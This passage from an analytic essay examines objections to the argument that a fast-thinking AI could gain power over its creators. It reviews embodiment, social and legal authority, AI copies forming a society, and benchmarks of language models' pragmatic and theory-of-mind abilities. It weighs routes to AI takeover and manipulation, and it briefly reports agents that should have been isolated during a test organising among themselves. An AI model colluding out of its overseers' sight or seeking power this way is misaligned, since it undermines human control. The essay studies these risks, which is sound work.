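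Landgrebe and Smith have some reason to distrust test scores. Their October 2026 paper describes how OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of these problems, and signs that models had seen some solutions during training. Leaked solutions make scores too high, although some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which makes scores too low. FrontierMath might have similar problems, but nobody could have leaked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed.

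The same paper predicts that machines will be unable to handle sequences of tokens that are absent from their training material. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, is such a sequence. Defenders of the prediction could say that AI only recombined familiar steps, but mathematicians do that too, and if the prediction allows for such a proof, it rules out little.

A more plausible answer is that a body matters least in mathematics. Numbers have no smell or weight, and a mathematician can work on them with closed eyes. Mathematics also fits an exception that Landgrebe and Smith made in 2019, when they explained how machines had come to beat people at the board game Go. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries many moves and learns to prefer those that score well, so the method works only where a machine can do the scoring. Software can check a proof written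 out in full formal detail, but scoring an attempt to console someone is much harder.

This answer is hard to reconcile with what Smith wrote in 2024. Following the philosopher Michael Polanyi, Smith held that science depends on personal skill and judgement that nobody can turn into rules, and on a fascination with order that is particularly clear in pure mathematicians. Smith expected AI models to fail at science for these reasons, so mathematics was not an obvious exception before the machines succeeded at it. But people posed the Erdős and Riemann problems, and choosing which questions are worth asking may require something the machines lack.

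These results show that a system without a living body can contribute original work at the highest level of a demanding intellectual field. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines can only handle what they have seen before. The results do not establish that a machine can do everything a person can.

### What a body teaches

None of this refutes the weak claim, which has a long history. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people's bodies and needs make some things stand out as relevant, and that people do not find their way around the world by applying rules to facts. A program, he argued, would have to search its stored facts for the ones that mattered. He was criticising programs built from explicit rules, so much of his criticism does not apply to language models, which learn from examples. Dreyfus later took more interest in systems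 that learn, but thought they could generalise as people do only if they had human needs and a humanlike body.

Supporters of enactive cognition see thinking as something a living creature does in dealing with its surroundings, not as information processing. Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann apply this to language, which they think depends on having a body, taking part in life with others and being at risk. The education writer Stephen Downes thinks they are wrong in interesting ways, and knows of nobody who claims that language models contain all of language.

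In *Born Supremacy*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Matt Jones (2026) calls human intelligence "inhabited". When someone describes slicing a tomato, many listeners imagine the resistance of the knife and the smell of the fruit. Each of the few chunks in human working memory can call up a network of lived experience, so Jones finds it misleading to compare that memory with a context window of several hundred pages. This is a fair warning about the speed argument's third premise, since a machine that holds more text does not necessarily hold more of what matters. But Jones grants that machines can acquire motor skills, and thinks what they lack is the pride and struggle of mastering one. A machine could outmanoeuvre its creators without that pride.

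Dumouchel (2019), in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, takes the more moderate position that minds with different bodies will have different abilities. Where a chair is matters to a person, who may want to sit on it or avoid bumping into it, while nothing that today's artificial systems know matters to them. Dumouchel attributes this difference to how people have chosen to build the systems, and leaves open whether future ones could be closer to human intelligence.

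Machines have progressed more slowly on physical tasks than on mathematics. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a million-dollar bet on what AI would be unable to do by the end of 2025. Smith reproduces the list, which includes driving reliably in an unfamiliar place despite oddities such as hand-lettered signs, learning to ride a mountain bike on forest trails, and babysitting in a strange house. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, but mostly in areas their operators have mapped.

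Language models have also had trouble steering robots. In 2025 the company Andon Labs published Butter-Bench, a test in which language models direct a simple robot through household errands such as delivering butter. The best model scored 40 per cent, and people averaged 95. The models did worst at planning multi-step movements and understanding social situations. The test did not require fine control of limbs, so clumsy hardware does not explain the gap. Newer models may do much better.

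To test the weak claim, researchers would have to separate a lack of knowledge from the lack of a body. They could give a person and a language model the same remote-controlled robot in a house that neither has seen, and ask each to look after an elderly resident for a day, with a nurse standing by. If the person managed and the model did not, the model would be missing knowledge, because both used the same robot. Researchers could then let the model practise. If it caught up within hours, people would have learned little from having bodies that a machine can't learn from their writing and films. If it needed years of data from cameras and touch sensors, the weak claim would be right about today's models, but engineers could supply the missing experience without a living body.

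How much this matters for power depends on which skills the machine lacks. A machine that can't ride a mountain bike may be able to ask someone who can. But Smith's examples of practical knowledge also include resolving a dispute, managing a company and commanding a special forces squadron. A machine that was bad at those would struggle to gain power over people, even if it was very good at proving theorems.

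## The objection that power comes from society, not from single minds

A machine might have every skill that a person has and still gain little power, if people owe most of their power to the societies they live in. François Chollet, the engineer who wrote the deep-learning software Keras, argued for this in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet was attacking Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, but much of the essay applies equally to a mind that is only fast. Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

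### Brains and their surroundings

Chollet holds that intelligence is situational, meaning that a brain can do little without a body, an upbringing, a culture and a set of problems to work on. A gifted child born ten thousand years ago learned one language, of perhaps 5,000 words, and never saw writing. Chollet thinks that even today people's surroundings offer them less than their brains could use. If so, a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more.

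The main evidence for this is that very clever people do not rule the world. Chollet argues that if the brain set the limit, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems no one else could and gain exceptional control over their surroundings, but mostly they don't. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who discussed the essay on a blog in 2017, agrees that intelligence alone has rarely made anyone influential. His example is William James Sidis, a prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and spent much of his adult life in clerical jobs.

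Chollet also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including worlds without any patterns, while the real world has many. For example, Laplace's rule of succession predicts coin tosses by putting the probability of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about two thirds. The rule starts with no information about the coin, yet it soon does well with a coin of any bias and loses very little if the coin is fair. A person is more general still, because they would also notice if heads and tails alternated. Some minds can therefore be much more general than others in the real world, even if none would work in every conceivable world.

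That deals with the theorem, but Chollet's observation about clever people doesn't depend on it, and neither does the claim that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions.

### A long wait for technology

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna, who have studied how this outside store of intelligence grows, describe a society as a collective brain. People copy useful skills from one another, combine them and change them a little, sometimes by mistake, until the society can do things that none of its members could have worked out alone. How fast this happens depends on how many people there are, how well connected they are and how accurately they learn.

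Henrich's examples include the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who in 1861 ran out of food in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate the local nardoo fern, as the Yandruwandha did, but apparently without the preparation that makes it safe, and both died. Nothing was wrong with their brains, but they lacked a recipe that probably took many generations to develop.

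Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory in 2014. Volunteers learned to use image-editing software and passed on what they had learned to the next group, for ten generations. Skill built up over the generations when each learner could draw on five predecessors, but hardly improved when each had only one. The result supports the importance of connections, although an hour of image editing is a much simpler task than inventing agriculture.

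A society can also hold more knowledge than any of its members understands. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy later let people coordinate over periods longer than a lifetime.

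David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, uses this history to argue against the comparison with chimpanzees that Carlsmith called suggestive. He points out that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of cultural evolution and not because people were born smarter.

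The objection is too strong as it stands. Long before farming, people had fire, spears and clothing, and had crossed the sea to Australia, while chimpanzees stayed in Africa and never built up much technology over the generations. Something about human brains, perhaps the capacity for language and teaching, must therefore have been necessary. But people had brains about as large as ours for most of 300,000 years before anyone built a city, a delay that is hard to explain if intelligence alone brings power.

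One of Yudkowsky's examples fits Chapman's account rather well. Somebody in 1517 would not recognise the design of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Yudkowsky uses this to suggest how baffling a cleverer mind's strategies might be. But people's brains have hardly changed since 1517, and people understand the design today because they inherited knowledge that took a great many others centuries to produce.

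### What the careers of geniuses can show

Yudkowsky has a better reply to the point about clever people, which is that they all have nearly the same brain. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's. The mathematician John von Neumann's career would have gone the same way whether or not a mind a million times as fast as his could transform the world, so his career is not evidence either way. The size of such a mind's advantage remains unknown.

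Yudkowsky uses the board game Go as an example of a machine going far beyond the human range. Players had built up their knowledge of Go over many centuries, through records of games and masters who taught children, much as Chollet describes. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself for three days and became far stronger than any person. In Go, at least, a machine did not need the culture that every human champion had needed.

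Go is an unusually favourable case, however, because a computer can play and score millions of games by itself. It cannot hold millions of elections to find out which speeches work, or run millions of companies to learn how to manage one. A machine might practise in simulations, but these would be only as good as somebody's understanding of voters and companies.

Yudkowsky also mentions a game in which the world's best chess player, Garry Kasparov, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum under the guidance of four chess masters. Together, the crowd had thousands of times as much brain tissue as Kasparov. Yudkowsky concludes that people often combine their thinking inefficiently, because speech is slow. The game is a good reason not to assume that a society is as clever as the sum of its members. But building an airliner is much easier to divide among many people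 than choosing a chess move, and a single engineer of Kasparov's ability could not compete with Boeing.

Yudkowsky concedes that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but still had to run their experiments on ordinary computers, progress might be only fifty times as fast. That number is a guess, and how much the slowness of the outside world would limit a faster mind is a large, separate question. But even a fivefold gain would refute Chollet's statement that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

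Barak also disagrees with Chollet, though more mildly. He argues that *Homo sapiens* has made a lot of progress in 200,000 years, so anyone who could simulate a population of average people, larger and faster than the real one, would speed up scientific discovery. He thinks progress is more likely to keep accelerating because people keep using their tools to build better ones. Because his simulated population is also a society, the example suggests that machines together might overtake humankind but offers little support for the idea that one machine could.

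### Why people obey

Chollet's clever people lack power partly because nobody has a reason to obey them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's main argument in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) is that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate. He argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, then Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. If it is a talent for handling abstract concepts, physicists should be running the world, and they aren't. Trump has power because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and the government gives its president a great deal of authority.

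Patel thinks that intelligence does more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave, but a country with many people like him was able to build a global empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does. The Trevithick example doesn't depend on this comparison between nations, which is weak evidence because prosperity itself raises test scores by improving schooling and health, and because many researchers distrust the national figures.

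*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an online essay, replies that powerful people do use the greatest intelligence available, since they hire the physicists. It argues that intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient, because people also need courage and goals. Computers don't need courage, it says, and people will give them goals. They can also hire both people and other AI systems. The essay may be right about courage, but it leaves out what Patel was writing about. A machine that offers someone a job needs money, and the person needs some reason to believe the machine will pay.

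Patel accepts that a digital mind could have all of Trump's skills and drives. If the speed argument's first premise covers every kind of thinking, the machine has those skills by assumption, but it still doesn't hold political office. American law reserves the presidency for people, so a machine that understood voters perfectly could not run, though it could advise a candidate who did. Political advisers have sometimes had great influence, but their employers have often dismissed them.

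In November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel forecast that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because of progress in mathematics, which relies on the kind of abstract talent he had called a poor guide to who holds power. The forecast is about what machines will be able to do, so it does not contradict the May essay, which is about how far ability brings power.

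Still, the forecast makes the May essay less reassuring. Experts in every field presumably include campaign managers, negotiators and chief executives, who are skilled at winning cooperation. And Patel had never predicted that people would remain more powerful than AI. He expected automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. A firm has a bank account, contracts and a legal identity, which give it some of the authority that a mind alone lacks. If machines match the best experts by 2030, such firms could appear much sooner than Patel expected in May.

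### People with machines of their own

People will also have AI to help them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but remained tools. They expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of directing and checking AI.

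The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the important question about AI is how it affects power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. In Lazar's terms this is "power to", whereas Patel was writing about "power over". People have gained most of their ability to modify their environment through technology, so a better AI tool adds to human power. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. On this view, to become more powerful than its creators, a machine would have to outdo them while they were using AI themselves.

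*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that if an AI is compared with a person plus an AI, the machine can never get ahead by definition, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the person. It cites "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. Kasparov argued from 1998 until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest computer playing alone, but according to the essay, the human partner had become useless by about 2013.

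The chess example shows that human input can stop improving decisions, but not that people lose control, because chess programs have never had any power over players, who can still close the program. The example applies to power only if people who defer to a machine's advice eventually become unable to refuse it. That could happen where refusing is expensive. For example, a company may not survive if it overrules its machine's advice while all its rivals follow theirs.

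Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think chess is unusual. In slides for a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates three kinds of limit on human performance. The limit in chess is computation, which machines have in abundance. The limit in writing is intrinsic to the task, and the limit in medical research is a lack of knowledge. If most tasks resemble writing or medical research, faster thinking would give a machine only a small advantage over people.

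Experiments can partly show how close people are to the intrinsic limits. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance makes many events unpredictable for anyone. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best forecasting programs on the site Metaculus, on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, whereas in spring 2025 they had led by 20. The prediction has held so far. If chance sets the limit and people are already near it, the programs should now stop improving much relative to people, whereas a clear lead for the programs would mean that the limit applied only to people.

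That has already happened in predicting the shapes of proteins. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, people had got stuck at about 40 per cent accuracy before the program AlphaFold reached about 90.

By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were placing more weight on how good AI might become. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they are preparing to measure whether AI can automate AI research. They still think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. AI may find new drugs quickly, for instance, but patients will get them only after clinical trials. The researchers also see a widening gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to check and its slower progress on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do research and write it up, expert reviewers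 firmly rejected the papers.

Kapoor and colleagues do not treat the obstacles as permanent. They want to find out how to test drugs faster, and they say institutions need serious reform to keep doing their jobs. If they succeed, society will adopt AI more quickly, which would help patients but also remove some of the obstacles that now slow a machine from gaining power. The rejected papers may not be reassuring for long either, since AI was weak at mathematics until recently.

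Equipping people with AI works as a defence only if their AI is roughly as good as the machine they are up against and is actually on their side. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would help meet the first condition, but much less so if a developer kept its strongest system to itself. An engineer with last year's model may be better off than one with none, but could still be badly outmatched.

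### What a machine can inherit by reading

Unlike Chollet's child in the jungle, who never learns to read, a language model begins with more of civilisation's written knowledge than any person could read in a lifetime. If a mind's abilities depend on the culture around it, a language model has had exceptionally good conditions for developing them. Evans and colleagues go further and describe language models as the product of human social life, trained on what people have said to one another over many generations.

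Muthukrishna thinks AI can also add to what it inherits by searching the whole human cultural record for patterns that neither individuals nor cultural evolution would find, according to Baillie Gifford's *AI isn't coming for your job, it's coming for your mind* (2026). AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, found strategies that centuries of human play had missed. Human players then studied them and made measurably better decisions. The collective brain therefore gained from the machine, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the best players still lost to it.

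Some social scientists doubt that absorbing a culture makes a model a member of it. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that seeing language models as agents in the making is a category error. They compare the models to markets and bureaucracies, which organise relations among people. In their view, someone who asks a model for advice is in effect consulting the thousands of people who wrote its training texts, under the illusion of talking to a machine. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), which they wrote with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, adds that such technologies depend on people who can revise their beliefs and invent new goals, because without innovation there would be nothing worth imitating.

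This accurately describes where a model's knowledge comes from, but that origin does not limit what the model can do with the knowledge. The mathematical proofs of 2026 were new, and Genewein and colleagues list other recent products of AI, including faster ways to multiply matrices and improved circuits for computer chips. People also learned nearly everything they know from others, and they can still act for themselves.

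Reading gives a machine only the parts of civilisation that are knowledge. A machine may know from its training how a steelworks operates, but it has no steelworks, no trained crew and no supplier who trusts it to pay for iron ore. The reply that a machine can learn a culture by reading answers Chollet's claim that a mind needs a culture to learn from, but it does little to answer Patel's claim about authority, because nobody acquires an office by reading about it.

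### A society of copies

A reader who commented on Patel's essay suggested an answer to the objection. One human alone on the savannah has little power, while a large enough group has a great deal. But a single AI is already a group, because it can copy itself and the copies can share their memories. Even if power comes from society, as the critics say, the copies could form that society. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in MIRI's reply to Chollet, arguing that it matters little to everyone else whether they face one program or a hundred, if the hundred pursue their goals coherently.

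This reply depends on the machine being able to copy itself, which is not a premise of the speed argument. The premises of that argument are only that the machine has speed, memory and a way to talk to people, and a machine could have all of these while confined to one computer. Turing imagined machines that sharpen their wits by talking to each other, but that requires several machines. To copy itself, a machine would need access to its own files, and somebody would have to provide a computer for each copy.

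Copies may also make a poor society, because they are so alike. Suppose that n copies each estimate some quantity, that the variance of each copy's error is σ², and that the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the copies' errors have a correlation ρ of 0.9 because the same training gave them the same blind spots, averaging the answers of a million copies reduces the typical error by only about 5 per cent. If ρ is 0.2, as it might be among people with varied backgrounds, averaging ten people's answers almost halves the error. These correlations are only illustrations, and copies can do more than average their guesses. They can divide a job between them, and they will have more to tell each other if each spends some time on different work before they pool their memories.

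Evans and colleagues think this kind of division has begun. An AI agent can now start copies of itself, give each a part of a complicated task and combine the results. They also report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out their thinking before they answer, often produce something like an argument between several points of view. When researchers strengthened this tendency, the models did better on hard problems. But a debate within one model is only loosely a society, because none of the participants has seen anything that the others have not.

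Larger groups have produced mixed results. *Superminds Test* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to see whether a large population of agents could do more than its individual members. On complex reasoning, the agents did no better than single leading models, and sometimes worse. They rarely combined information spread among them and often failed at trivial coordination, and most posts received no reply. Evidently, large numbers alone are not enough to make a society, but Moltbook's agents had no common task and might have done better with one. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), the evaluation group METR found that many agents that should have been working in isolation during a test had organised among themselves.

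Genewein and colleagues treat large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from collectives, but think these will include people, who will keep a place in the institutions that govern them. Their history of earlier leaps cannot settle whether that will happen, because every civilisation so far has consisted of humans only for lack of any other minds.

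Even a well-organised society of copies would begin without property, votes or offices. It would be like a million brilliant engineers arriving in a country where they could not legally own anything or hold office. They might still become powerful if enough employers hired them and came to rely on their work, but they would have to gain that power through their hosts' institutions, and the hosts could change the rules in the meantime. The hosts would have much less control if the newcomers could supply one another with everything they needed.

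## The objection that human communication is different in kind

To gain power through human institutions, a machine would have to deal with the people who run them. The speed argument's fourth premise is that the machine can communicate with people, but some critics doubt that this is enough. They hold that people understand one another in a way that depends on being human, and that a machine would miss most of what people mean.

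### More thoughts than words

Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, put numbers on this idea. Neil Lawrence, now a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, begins with prediction. To act intelligently, people have to predict what will happen, and much of that depends on what other people do. They could predict one another easily if they shared all their thoughts, but they think far more than they can say. Lawrence measures the mismatch with a ratio that he calls the embodiment factor:

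embodiment factor = computing power / communication bandwidth

Lawrence puts a person's computing power at about 10¹⁸ operations per second, an estimate of what a computer would need to simulate a brain. He puts the bandwidth of talking or reading at about 100 bits per second, rounded up from an estimate of 60. The ratio of computing power to bandwidth is therefore about 10¹⁶. A desktop computer of the time performed about 10¹⁰ operations per second and could send about 10⁹ bits per second, so its ratio was only about 10. Lawrence compares the human mind to a Formula 1 engine in a car with bicycle wheels, and the computer to a go-kart with a small engine and sensible tyres.

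Since people can't share one picture of the world, each person keeps a private one that includes other people. In conversation, they compare and adjust these pictures. A speaker needs some idea of what the listener already thinks, and the listener needs some idea of why the speaker chose those words. When their pictures agree well enough, a very small signal can convey a lot of meaning.

Lawrence's best example came from the playwright Beau Willimon. A man who knows that his partner's mother is seriously ill comes home to find his partner sitting silently on the sofa. He goes straight to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears, because she realises he knows what has happened. Lawrence likens the gesture to a parity check, a single bit that engineers add to a message so the receiver can check that it arrived correctly. The gesture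 contains almost no information, but it confirms that the two people already understand each other.

Computers have not needed to economize in this way, because they can send their results almost as fast as they produce them. Lawrence wonders whether the drink would be comforting or spooky if a digital assistant had made it, since people arguably can't share with a computer the experiences that give the gesture its meaning. The scene would make no sense between two computers, because if one were so attached to the other, it could copy itself onto the other machine.

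Lawrence developed the argument further in his 2024 book *The Atomic Human* and a series of talks. The notes for one talk, *Law and the Atomic Human*, describe how Jean-Dominique Bauby, a magazine editor, wrote a memoir after a stroke had left him able to move only one eyelid. He chose each letter by blinking, and worked four hours a day for ten months at two minutes a word. If an English word carries about 12 bits, Bauby was communicating at 6 bits a minute. At that pace he would have produced roughly 36,000 words, which a gigabit connection could carry in less than half a millisecond. Lawrence thinks everyone is in something like Bauby's position compared with a computer.

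In a July 2026 talk, Lawrence expressed the ratio as a waiting time. A computer would need 20 minutes to communicate one second of its computing, while a person would need 5 billion years. He now puts human bandwidth at 2,000 bits a minute, or about 33 bits a second. The two times differ by a factor of about 10¹⁴, close to the 10¹⁵ implied by the 2017 figures.

### What a speaker intends

Philosophers and psychologists had reached a similar view of conversation without measuring bandwidth. In *Meaning* (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that to mean something is to intend someone to believe it, partly because they recognise that intention. A man who sees a photograph of his wife with her lover will learn of the affair whether or not he thinks anyone meant him to know. He will learn of it from a drawing of the same scene only if he realises the artist is trying to tell him something.

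Grice added in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that listeners expect speakers to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say neither too much nor too little. If a tutor's reference for a philosophy student mentions only good English and regular attendance, the reader concludes that the student is bad at philosophy, because a cooperative tutor would have mentioned any talent for the subject.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson replaced Grice's rules with a single principle in *Relevance* (1986). A remark is more relevant the more it changes what the listener believes, and the less effort it takes to interpret. Anyone who speaks implies that listening will be worth the effort, so the listener looks for a meaning that justifies it. If someone who is offered coffee replies "Coffee would keep me awake", the listener will take this as a refusal if the speaker is on the way to bed, but as an acceptance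 if the speaker has an essay to finish.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared children with apes. In one kind of experiment, a person hides food in one of several containers and then points to the right one. Chimpanzees often look where the person is pointing but then choose at random, although they do well if the person reaches for the container as if to take the food. Children just over a year old understand the pointing. In *Origins of Human Communication* (2008), Tomasello argues that apes understand what others are trying to get, but do not expect anyone to be helping them. He attributes children's expectation of help to shared intentionality, the capacity for joint goals and attention.

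The accounts differ on what is special to humans. Tomasello thinks it is shared intentionality. Sperber and Wilson put more weight on a highly developed ability to think about other people's thoughts, including their thoughts about one's own. Grice was analysing meaning, not proposing a theory of what separates people from animals, but his definition requires a speaker to have intentions about what someone else will recognise.

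All of this is much better evidence about chimpanzees than about machines, because a language model, unlike a chimpanzee, has been trained on a vast record of human conversation. Gaining power also may not require the full human kind of communication. A confidence trickster only pretends to share the victim's goals, so the two have no joint goal in Tomasello's sense, but the victim still hands over the money. Similarly, a reader who assumes that there is an intention behind a machine's message may act on the message even if there is none. But a trickster has to understand the victim well, so it matters how well machines can do that.

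### Operations, bits and tokens

Lawrence's figures, which make machines look very unlike people, combine different kinds of quantities. Operations per second divided by bits per second gives operations per bit, and nobody knows how to count a brain's operations. The 10¹⁸ is an estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a brain, which may be far more than the thinking itself requires. *Law and the Atomic Human* uses a weather-forecasting computer with about a sixtieth of that power as its stand-in for the brain. It also converts operations to bits, at 64 bits per operation. This makes the units match but multiplies the figures for person and machine equally, so the comparison stays the same.

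A bigger problem is that the desktop computer in the table is sending data by cable to another machine, while the speed argument depends on communication with people. People can take in text on a screen only as fast as they can read, so a machine that talks to them faces the same limit on conveying its meaning as a human speaker.

A rough calculation, which is not Lawrence's, shows how much difference this makes. A language model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses (parameters are the numbers adjusted during training). A model that uses 50 billion to 500 billion parameters performs 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per token. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, since 2¹⁷ is 131,072. The model therefore performs around 10¹⁰ operations for each bit it communicates.

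| | Computing | Communication | Operations per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer, 2017 | 10¹⁰ operations per second | 10⁹ bits per second | 10 |
| Language model writing text | 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per token | at most 17 bits per token | about 10¹⁰ |
| Person | 10¹⁸ operations per second | 100 bits per second | 10¹⁶ |

The model's ratio is a billion times the desktop computer's and a millionth of the person's. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning that nobody reads before giving a 100-token answer, its ratio rises about a hundredfold, to 10¹². If we substitute the weather computer for the brain, the person's ratio falls to about 10¹⁴. The gap between the model and the person would then be a factor of about a hundred, compared with a million billion in the 2017 table.

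Copies of a machine could still exchange files at a rate people can't match, so Lawrence's contrast holds for communication between machines. But a model that writes to people faces a constraint much like theirs. Researchers can test whether it uses its few words well.

### Reading between the lines

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave eight language models 943 multiple-choice items in English and 943 in Chinese. The items covered jokes, irony, metaphors, lies, indirect requests and other cases where people do not say outright what they mean. Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 97 per cent on short, purpose-written English items. On longer exchanges adapted from the American comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, it scored 95 per cent for irony, 87 for remarks that imply something by breaking Grice's rules and 78 for picking the real punchline of a joke from five options. It did about as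 well with a Chinese comedy. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, averaged 57 per cent on the short English items and found only 18 per cent of the English punchlines, no better than guessing.

The researchers switched off or minimized the models' built-in reasoning, so these scores may understate what the models can do. On the television dialogue, Cao and colleagues found that the models were more likely than people to mistakenly take a remark literally. Prompting the models to consider what the speaker was thinking made literal readings a smaller share of their errors.

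People had a clear lead in a harder test. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) kept a question the same and changed the situation around it. A father who asks "Have you done your homework?" while his daughter is playing a game is scolding her, but a student who asks it in a panic before class is confessing. On 400 difficult items with five possible answers each, people averaged 88 per cent. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67 per cent, and the weakest, GPT-5-Nano, scored 45. In one item, an older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, while a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

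The size of that gap depends partly on how the researchers chose the items. They kept only those on which at least four of five people agreed, then favoured ones on which models agreed less with people. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it exaggerates how often they would matter in ordinary conversation. For more ordinary prompts, *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports that GPT-4's interpretations matched people's very closely, with an R² of 0.97 (1 is a perfect fit) for prompts that express a feeling.

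The tendency to read literally also appears with simple sentences. Someone who hears "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five pounds" usually concludes that they won't get the money if they don't mow it, although that doesn't follow logically. According to *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the models it tested handled the strict logic of such sentences well but had trouble with what people read into them. When a literal reading conflicted with a richer one, the models tended to choose the literal one.

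These results conflict with the idea that machines cannot understand implied meaning. The models understand a great deal of it, and the better ones understand much more than the small ones. They do less well when the meaning depends on subtle details of the situation, which is probably where a negotiator or manipulator would most need to be right.

### Knowing what someone else believes

Each member of Lawrence's couple also needed to keep track of what the other knew. Psychologists test this ability in children with false-belief tasks. In one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look when she returns. To answer "in the basket", the child has to separate what Sally believes from what is true.

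Language models were passing such tests by 2023. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by the psychologist Michal Kosinski, who used forty newly written tasks so that the model couldn't have memorised the answers. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. In a larger set of tests published in 2024, it matched adults on false beliefs and beat them on irony.

Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, showed how fragile this ability could be. In a standard task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that anyone could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that the person would expect chocolate, apparently because it had learned how such stories usually go. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but researchers still disagree about the question, as *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a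 shared value slot* (2026) records.

*DialToM* (2026) cites two earlier benchmarks that show a more practical weakness. Leading models tracked people's mental states but failed to apply what they had tracked. In one benchmark, a shopper picks up a can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside and walks to the till. Models could generally work out that the shopper didn't know about the mould, but they were much less reliable at predicting that the shopper would therefore pay for the can. Anyone planning to influence people needs to predict what they will do. A model that reasons before answering may often manage this, since the missing inference is short.

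### Building common ground

Common ground is what two people both know and know that they share. It grows during a conversation as each person signals that they have understood the other. Psychologists study this with games in which partners must describe things that have no obvious name.

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had 109 participants play a game with tangrams, figures made of simple geometric shapes. Participants played with another person or with GPT-5, and did not know which. In each of 50 rounds, one partner described a figure and the other tried to pick it out of ten. They then learned whether the choice was right and swapped roles. Each figure came up five times.

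| Pair | Accuracy, first ten rounds | Accuracy, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% |

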